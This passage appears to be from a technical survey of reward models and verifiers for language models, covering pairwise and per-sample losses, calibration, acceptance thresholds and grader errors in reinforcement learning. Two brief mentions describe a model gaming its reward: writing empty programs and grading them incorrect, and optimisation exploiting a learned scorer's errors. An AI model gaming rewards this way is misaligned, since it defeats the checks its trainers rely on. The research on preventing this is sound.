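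The single judge was sometimes inconsistent. For one problem about the perimeter of a hexagon, two correct solutions used the same method and reached 42. The judge gave one a 0.9999 probability of being correct and the other 0.0006, which is a log loss of 7.4. Because the judge writes its reasoning before the verdict, one bad line of reasoning can cause this kind of error. Averaging over several written checks, as Zhang and colleagues did, should make such errors less common.

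#### Pairs and single programs in V1

In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) first compared the two ways of judging without extra training. A language model wrote 16 programs for each coding problem and graded them from 1 to 10, either separately or in pairs. In the pair version, larger wins counted for more, and later comparisons matched programs with similar records, as in a Swiss chess tournament.

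On the CodeContests benchmark, GPT-OSS-20B chose a correct program for 73.3% of problems when it graded programs in pairs and 66.1% when it graded them separately. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the figures were 46.1% and 39.4%. On SWE-bench Lite, which has 300 real software issues, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eight patches for each issue. Selecting a patch by grading pairs resolved 33.3% of the issues, and selecting one by grading each patch separately resolved 28.3%, a difference of 15 issues.

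The pair version can use up to 48 comparisons for 16 programs, whereas grading each program once takes 16 calls to the model. The pair version still did better when both methods used the same total number of calls. With 64 calls per problem, including the calls used to write the programs, Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved about 45% of coding problems with pairs and 33% with separate grades.

Ties explain part of this advantage. On one problem with four correct programs, separate grading gave 12 of the 16 programs the maximum grade, then chose one that was too slow to pass the tests. A reward model with a scalar head can give each program a slightly different score, so ties are much less of a problem. The result therefore doesn't show how the pair version would compare with a reward model trained on correctness labels.

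Singh and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct both to write programs and to grade them. They trained one version to grade pairs of programs and another to grade single programs, both with rewards instead of cross-entropy. On LiveCodeBench-v5, the pair version chose a correct program for 53.9% of problems and the single version for 47.4%. The pair version was also 6.8 points ahead on LiveCodeBench-v6 and 7.3 points ahead on CodeContests.

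Better grading explains only part of the difference. On CodeContests, the pair version's programs were already about 6 points more accurate before any selection, so most of the 7.3-point difference may come from better programs. The pair version also trained its grading only on pairs with at least one correct program. Without this restriction, the model could earn an easy reward by writing empty programs and grading them as incorrect.

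### Training with both losses

A reward model can also train one score with both losses. For a correct answer with score s₁ and an incorrect answer with score s₂, the joint loss is

L = −log σ(s₁) − log(1 − σ(s₂)) − λ log σ(s₁ − s₂)

where λ sets the weight of the pairwise part. For a query whose answers are all correct or all incorrect, only the per-sample part remains, so the query still contributes to training.

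The gradients show what each part does. In this table, 23 is the correct answer to query B, 13 is the incorrect answer, and λ is 1. Each cell gives the gradient for 23, then the gradient for 13.

| Scores of 23 and 13 | Per-sample gradients | Pairwise gradients | Joint gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 4 | −0.01, 0.98 | −0.27, 0.27 | −0.28, 1.25 |
| −4 and −5 | −0.98, 0.01 | −0.27, 0.27 | −1.25, 0.28 |

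The pairwise part pushes the scores apart by the same amount in both rows. The per-sample part mainly lowers the score of 13 in the first row and raises the score of 23 in the second, which corrects the level.

If the two labels are independent, the same score gaps minimise both losses. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the joint loss therefore gives the same scores as the per-sample loss alone.

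The two losses can conflict when the labels depend on each other. In the earlier example, two math solutions can't both be right, and their probabilities of being right are 0.6 and 0.3. The per-sample loss is minimised at a larger score gap than the pairwise loss is. With λ = 1, the joint loss is lowest when the model gives the answers probabilities of about 0.56 and 0.34. The ranking is still right, but the probabilities are slightly wrong. Their average stays at 0.45 because the pairwise gradients cancel within the query.

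The joint loss can still help when data or model capacity is limited, because it puts more weight on distinguishing between answers to the same query. On queries A and B, outputting only the pass rates cuts the per-sample loss by 19% but the sum of the two average losses by only 9%, so the model gains less from this shortcut. In Lee and colleagues' simulations with squared error, a suitable mixture performed nearly as well as the better of the two losses whenever the data contained useful comparisons.

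Another design gives a shared network two heads, one for each loss. Each head can then learn the scores that best fit its own loss, even when the labels depend on each other. A system could use the pairwise head to choose an answer and the per-sample head to decide whether to accept it. But the two heads may rank answers differently, so the system needs a rule for those cases.

#### Progress and preferences in robot videos

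*ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) uses three separate heads in a model that scores videos of robots. The query is an instruction, such as putting a marker in a pen holder, and the answer is a video of an attempt. One head estimates how much of the task is done at each frame. Another predicts whether the task is complete, using binary cross-entropy with weights that balance the two labels. The third compares two videos and predicts which one carries out the instruction better. Training minimises the sum of the three losses.

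The third head is a pairwise judge, not a Bradley-Terry head that compares two separately computed scores. Its loss affects the progress estimates only through the network the heads share.

Liang and colleagues measured how well the final progress estimates ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 when equal numbers of pairs are in the right and wrong order. They also measured the average difference between the estimates for successful and failed attempts.

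| Training | τ in new scenes | Success minus failure, new scenes | τ on simulated tasks | Success minus failure, simulated tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.63 | 0.11 |
| Preferences added, no failed attempts | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.74 | 0.22 |
| Preferences and failed attempts | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.46 |

If no estimates tie, the τ values for new scenes mean that about 66%, 77% and 82% of pairs were in the right order. The rise from 66% to 77% came from adding preferences without adding failed attempts. The training program made comparisons from successful videos alone by playing parts of them backwards or pairing videos of different tasks. When the tasks differ, the video that doesn't match the instruction is a swapped answer. It loses the comparison and gets a progress target of 0.

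On the simulated tasks, adding preferences lowered the correlation between estimated progress and time in successful videos from 0.96 to 0.90, but the correlation rose to 0.98 once training included failed attempts.

The further gain from failed attempts may be smaller with correctness labels. Many failed robot attempts had no progress label, because a robot can get partway through a task and then undo its work. The model could learn from these videos only by comparing them with better ones. An incorrect answer to a math problem already has the label 0, so the per-sample loss can use it without a comparison.

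## Using the score to select, reject and train

A system that uses an absolute probability of correctness can compare each answer with a fixed standard instead of only ranking it against others.

### Choosing a threshold

Suppose the penalty for accepting a wrong answer is nine times the penalty for rejecting a right one. If an answer has probability p of being correct, the expected penalty is 9(1 − p) for accepting it and p for rejecting it, so accepting has the lower expected penalty when p is above 0.9. In general, if the penalty is A for a false acceptance and R for a false rejection, the threshold on p is A/(A + R). The corresponding threshold on the score is ln(A/R), which is 2.20 here and 0 when the two penalties are equal.

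An engineer can apply this rule to every query and change the penalties without retraining the model. But the rule needs accurate probabilities. If answers with a predicted probability of 0.93 are correct only 80% of the time, accepting one carries an average penalty of 1.8, while rejecting it would carry an average penalty of 0.8.

Pairwise-trained scores don't support such a rule because each query has its own offset.

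### When every candidate is wrong

Suppose the generator gives four wrong answers to query B, which asks for a prime between 20 and 30. In this table, the pairwise-trained score is the correct logit plus an offset of 6.

| Answer | Pairwise-trained score | Sigmoid of that score | Calibrated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 3.6 | 0.97 | 0.08 |
| 21 | 2.1 | 0.89 | 0.02 |
| 25 | 1.4 | 0.80 | 0.01 |
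| 27 | 1.4 | 0.80 | 0.01 |

Both models rank 13 first. A threshold of 0.9 rejects all four answers when applied to the calibrated probabilities, but accepts 13 when applied to the sigmoid of the pairwise-trained score.

Rejecting every wrong candidate gets harder as the number of candidates, N, grows. If each wrong answer has an independent 2% chance of scoring above the threshold, at least one of 32 wrong answers will do so 48% of the time. A threshold that works well for single answers can therefore be too low when selecting the best of 32.

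The level of the scores also matters when a system combines answers, as in the weighted vote that Qualcomm's researchers used. Suppose three solutions to query B end in 13, each with a 0.2 probability of being correct, and one ends in 23 with a probability of 0.9. The totals are 0.6 and 0.9, so 23 wins. Adding 3 to all four scores changes the totals to 2.50 and 0.99, so 13 wins, even though the solution ending in 23 still has the highest score. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) gives a reason for weighting by probability. If the verifier is calibrated, multiplying the generator's probability of each text by the probability that the text is correct, then rescaling, gives the distribution of the generator's correct texts.

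### Comparison data with an option to reject

Comparison data can also teach a model what is acceptable if labellers may reject every answer. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, add this "outside option" and give it a fixed score of 0. If the answers have scores s₁ to s_J, the probability that the labeller chooses answer i is

e^(sᵢ) / (1 + Σⱼ e^(sⱼ))

The 1 in the denominator is e⁰, the term for rejecting everything. With two answers that score 1 and −1, the labeller chooses the first with probability 0.67, the second with probability 0.09 and neither with probability 0.24. Because the score for rejecting everything is fixed at 0, the model can no longer add an arbitrary offset to a query's scores without changing these probabilities. With only one answer, the formula becomes σ(s), so training on it is the same as using the per-sample loss.

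Rho and Lee tested the method on movie reviews written by a 270-million-parameter language model. A sentiment classifier gave each review a true score from −1 to 1, and a positive score counted as acceptable. A simulated labeller added random noise to the scores, then chose one of two reviews or neither. The reward model learned from 10,000 such choices. The noise was so large that even a review with the maximum score of 1 would be accepted only 73% of the time if it were the only candidate, so an accurate model would almost never give a probability above 0.9.

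When the system accepted any best-of-N winner that scored above 0, false acceptances rose from 104 with one sample to 210 with 32. Rho and Lee therefore raised the threshold with N. They collected scores on prompts that the generator almost never answered acceptably, and set the threshold so that the best of N answers passed as often as a single answer would pass a threshold of 0. For example, if 5% of single answers score above 0, only about 0.16% may score above the threshold for N = 32. The thresholds ranged from 0.26 for 4 samples to 0.75 for 32. The system first generated 16 answers, and generated 16 more only if none passed.

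| | Best of 32, threshold 0 | Two rounds of 16, raised thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| False acceptances | 210 | 63 |
| False rejections | 74 | 548 |
| Share of accepted answers that were acceptable | 88.0% | 94.3% |
| Share of acceptable answers that the system accepted | 95.4% | 65.7% |

The raised thresholds avoided 147 false acceptances but added 474 false rejections, so they are worthwhile only if a false acceptance is more than about 3.2 times as bad as a false rejection. When Rho and Lee kept the threshold at 0 and stopped after the first round if an answer passed, the average time fell from 7.98 to 6.16 seconds, and there were 225 false acceptances.

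These results show the effect of changing the threshold, because both systems used the same reward model. The experiment didn't include a Bradley-Terry model, so it doesn't measure the benefit of the outside option. The counts add up to 2,000, although the paper describes a test on 1,000 prompts.

### Measuring calibration

To measure calibration, researchers group answers by their predicted probability and compare each group's average probability with the share that is correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the two, weighted by group size. Suppose 600 answers have an average probability of 0.90 and 80% are correct, while another 400 have an average of 0.20 and 15% are correct. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.08.

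A low ECE doesn't mean that a model can tell right answers from wrong ones. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) points out that a model gets an ECE of zero if it gives every answer the average pass rate of the dataset. On queries A and B, a model that gives every answer its query's pass rate also has an ECE of zero. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the probability and the label, distinguishes these models. It is 0.25 for the constant prediction of 0.5, 0.19 for the pass-rate model and 0 for a model that always gives the correct label a probability of 1. However, a perfectly calibrated model usually has a Brier score above zero, so the Brier score alone doesn't measure calibration.

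### Turning pairwise scores into probabilities

The usual way to convert scores into probabilities is Platt scaling, which fits two numbers, a and b, on labelled answers:

p = σ(a·s + b)

A single a and b can't correct a score whose offset varies between queries. In the earlier example, right and wrong answers score 0 and −1 under query A, and 5 and 4 under query B, so any positive a gives the wrong answers to B higher probabilities than the right answers to A. An engineer would need a separate b for each query, which requires labelled answers to that query or a good estimate of its pass rate.

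Pairwise scores can still give calibrated probabilities that one answer will beat another, though not that either answer is correct. *RewardUQ* (2026) evaluates these probabilities with ECE. *WildReward* (2026) trained its reward model on ordered ratings instead of with the Bradley-Terry loss, then applied Platt scaling to the score gaps between chosen and rejected responses. It fitted the scaling on half of a benchmark's data and measured an ECE of 2.76% on the other half.

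### New queries and new generators

Cross-entropy favors accurate probabilities on the training data, but the scores may be inaccurate on new queries or on answers from another generator. *SWE-RM* measured the accuracy of these probabilities for reward models that read a software agent's attempt to fix an issue and output the probability of "YES". The models were trained with the ordinary next-token loss. With 500 training examples, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.481, about seven times as high as with 100,000.

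Another experiment varied the ratio of correct to incorrect attempts while keeping the amount of training data fixed. Qwen3-Coder-Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Max generated the test answers. The selection columns show how often the highest-scoring of 32 attempts was correct.

| Correct to incorrect in training | ECE, Flash | Selection, Flash | ECE, Max | Selection, Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 0.080 | 62.0% | 0.121 | 71.0% |
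| 1:1 | 0.132 | 60.8% | 0.157 | 70.2% |
| 1:2 | 0.235 | 61.0% | 0.371 | 69.4% |
| 1:4 | 0.185 | 61.6% | 0.299 | 71.8% |
| 1:8 | 0.349 | 60.2% | 0.541 | 70.6% |

The ratio greatly affected calibration but barely affected selection. Flash solves 51.6% of these issues in one attempt and Max solves 67.0%, so a model trained mostly on failures probably gives probabilities that are too low. The constant correction for a changed pass rate might remove much of this error, but not all of it, because the 2:1 training set matches Max's pass rate almost exactly and the ECE for Max was still 0.121.

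Training a reward model on attempts from the generator it will score does not always improve calibration. For Max, the ECE was 0.067 after training on Max's own attempts and 0.145 after training on Claude's. For Flash, it was higher after training on Flash's own attempts (0.148) than on Claude's (0.113). Training on both kinds gave 0.033 for Flash and 0.082 for Max. The final *SWE-RM* model had an ECE between 0.047 and 0.080 on three generators.

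Other measurements also show that calibration varies widely:

- Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026), in *Distributional Process Reward Models*, report that reward models for reasoning steps often overestimate the chance of success.
- In *Calibrated Reasoning* (2025), Qwen3-8B without special training gave most answers a rating of 10 out of 10, and only about half of these were correct. After training as a verifier, its ratings followed accuracy much more closely.
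- In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), training reduced the ECE of a 32-billion-parameter model from 26.72% to 5.18%, measured on three broad levels of quality instead of correctness.
- Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, cite a verifier that rejected 68% of wrong answers from weaker generators but only 17% of those from stronger ones.

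#### How well acceptance thresholds transfer

An engineer can also set a threshold directly from labelled answers, without trusting the stated probabilities. Balaji (2026), in *Certified by Abstention*, calculates how many labels this takes. Suppose the engineer wants 90% confidence that at most 10% of accepted answers are wrong. If the true error rate were 10%, m accepted answers would all be correct with probability 0.9ᵐ, which falls below 0.1 at m = 22. A threshold fixed in advance therefore requires at least 22 accepted answers with no errors. Choosing among 20 possible thresholds with a standard correction raises this to 51, or to about 195 if 5% of the accepted answers are wrong.

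Balaji tested logistic regressions that scored answers from seven open language models, using features such as token probabilities and hidden states. These scorers were simpler than most reward models. He set the thresholds for accepting answers on GSM8K math problems, with each language model's usual error rate as the limit on errors among accepted answers, and then applied them to other tasks. The error rate among accepted answers exceeded the limit in 40 of the 45 cases where the new task was harder, and in none of the 27 where it was easier. In the median case, the threshold barely lowered the error rate, which was still 94% of the rate from accepting every answer.

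On GSM8K itself, best-of-N selection could also push the error rate among accepted answers above the limit. For one scorer on Qwen3-4B, the rate rose from 0.87 times the limit with one sample to 1.52 times with 32. For a scorer of the same type on Qwen3.5-4B, it stayed at about 0.7 times the limit. Setting the threshold on answers chosen by the same best-of-N procedure restores the guarantee, but three of the four main scorers then accepted at most 0.5% of answers on average.

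### Yes-or-no labels for other qualities

The same kind of training can teach a reward model to judge qualities other than correctness, if each quality can be phrased as a yes-or-no question. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2025) calls this binary flexible feedback. The model receives a prompt, one response and a principle, such as "accuracy of information" or "code readability", and learns to output "Yes" if the response satisfies the principle and "No" if it doesn't. The reward is the log probability of "Yes" minus that of "No", as in other yes-token models.

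The researchers took the labels from an existing collection of written human feedback on about 40,000 pairs of responses. A language model extracted 1.2 million principles from the feedback, each with a verdict and a supporting quote. They dropped "partially" satisfied principles and kept only those on which the annotators' feedback agreed, leaving about 33,000 examples. Three volunteers checked a sample, and their majority verdict matched the extracted label 88.9% of the time.

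The comparison covers three reward models built on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and trained on similar prompts and responses. RM-Bench and JudgeBench test whether the better of two responses gets the higher score.

| Training | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry on preferences | 78.5 | 68.9 |
| Yes or no, helpfulness only | 79.9 | 71.4 |
| Yes or no, many principles | 83.6 | 76.3 |

Switching from preferences to yes-or-no labels for helpfulness raised the scores by 1.4 points on RM-Bench and 2.5 on JudgeBench. Using many principles added another 3.7 and 4.9 points, so most of the improvement came from naming the quality to judge. Some of the improvement also came from choosing a suitable principle for each test category. When Wang and colleagues used "accuracy of information" for every category, the third model's scores fell to 81.9 and 70.9. On math, it did no better than the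 Bradley-Terry model, scoring 81.9 against 82.7 on RM-Bench and tying at 82.1 on JudgeBench.

The researchers then trained Qwen3-32B using a version of the reward model that reasons before answering. Qwen3-32B's score on Arena Hard v2, a test of general chat, rose from 44.0 to 55.6. They didn't train the same model with a Bradley-Terry reward, so this result doesn't show which reward works better.

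### Score or probability as the reward

In reinforcement learning, a calibrated probability is a natural reward because it equals the average correctness label of the answers given that probability. An update based on it therefore matches, on average, an update based on the true labels. Using the raw score as the reward gives more weight to changes near certainty. Raising an answer's probability from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the score by 2.3, as much as raising it from 0.50 to 0.91.

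A common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to a query and compares their rewards. The advantage of answer i, which determines how strongly the update favours it, is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Subtracting the mean removes any offset shared by the raw scores of a query's answers, so the arbitrary offset of a pairwise-trained score does no harm here. It doesn't remove an offset that is added before the sigmoid. The table shows the gap between two answers' rewards at each stage, ignoring ε.

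| Scores | Gap in score | Gap in probability | Gap after dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and −1 | 2 | 0.46 | 2 |
| 5 and 3 | 2 | 0.04 | 2 |
| 5 and 4.9 | 0.1 | 0.0007 | 2 |

The first two rows differ only by an offset of 4, but the sigmoid shrinks the gap in the second row. This is appropriate if the scores come from a calibrated model, because both answers in that row are probably correct, but there is no good reason for it if they come from a pairwise-trained model.

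Dividing by the standard deviation makes the gap 2 in every row, including the last, where the difference may be pure noise. The division also enlarges small differences in larger groups. If four correct answers have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.98 and 0.97, their advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. A checker that gave all four a reward of 1 would produce no update. Gupta and Joshi describe one variant of GRPO that leaves out the division and another that discards groups with identical rewards. The second variant would rarely help with a learned score, since two answers seldom get exactly the same number.

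#### Two reward models that select equally well

*SWE-RM* found that best-of-N results can be a poor guide to how well a reward model will work in reinforcement learning. Two early reward models improved selection by 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. Training with the first went smoothly, but training with the second became unstable and collapsed. The second model's ECE was about three times as high, but its pooled AUC was also 0.095 lower, so the comparison doesn't show that calibration caused the difference. Comparing rewards within a group also removes some calibration errors, so the second model's weaker separation of right from wrong answers is a plausible cause.

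In a later experiment, they added the final model's probability to a reward based on unit tests. The agent trained this way solved 54.8% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for an agent trained with the test-based reward alone. Using only the probability as the reward gave faster progress at first but a weaker final result, which the researchers attribute to errors in the scores.

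### Grader errors during training

Suppose again that a grader accepts a share f of incorrect answers and rejects a share m of correct ones. The average reward is then f for an incorrect answer and 1 − m for a correct one. The gap between them, J = 1 − m − f, is the part of the training signal that remains after subtracting the group's mean. Gupta and Joshi report these rates:

| Grader | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | J |
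|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker on MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language model as judge on MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |

The third row comes from different data, with artificially corrupted wrong answers, so it isn't directly comparable with the other two.

If errors are random, theory predicts slower learning when J is positive, no learning when it is zero and collapse when it is negative. Experiments partly support this. In one study, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, which makes J equal to 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed when only 30% were reversed. In another study, reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

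False acceptances seem to do more harm than false rejections. In a code-generation experiment with J fixed at 0.3, the final score was 14.6 when most errors were false acceptances and 16.0 when most were false rejections, compared with 20.8 without errors. False rejections still do harm, and correcting those made by a rule-based checker raised a trained model's average from 51.8 to 54.5. They can also occur mainly on hard queries, where correct answers are already scarce. One verifier rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter.

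Optimisation can also exploit a learned scorer's errors, and Gupta and Joshi conclude that this does more damage than random errors.

Of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. Some Qwen results are hard to interpret because even random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards.

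An engineer who turns a reward model's probability into a reward of 0 or 1 can set the threshold to balance false acceptances against false rejections. If the probabilities are calibrated, J is largest when the threshold equals the overall pass rate. With a pass rate of 0.25, the engineer would reward any answer with a probability above 0.25, far below the 0.9 that suited the earlier example. Researchers disagree about whether to maximise J or to put more weight on avoiding false acceptances, which would favour a higher threshold.
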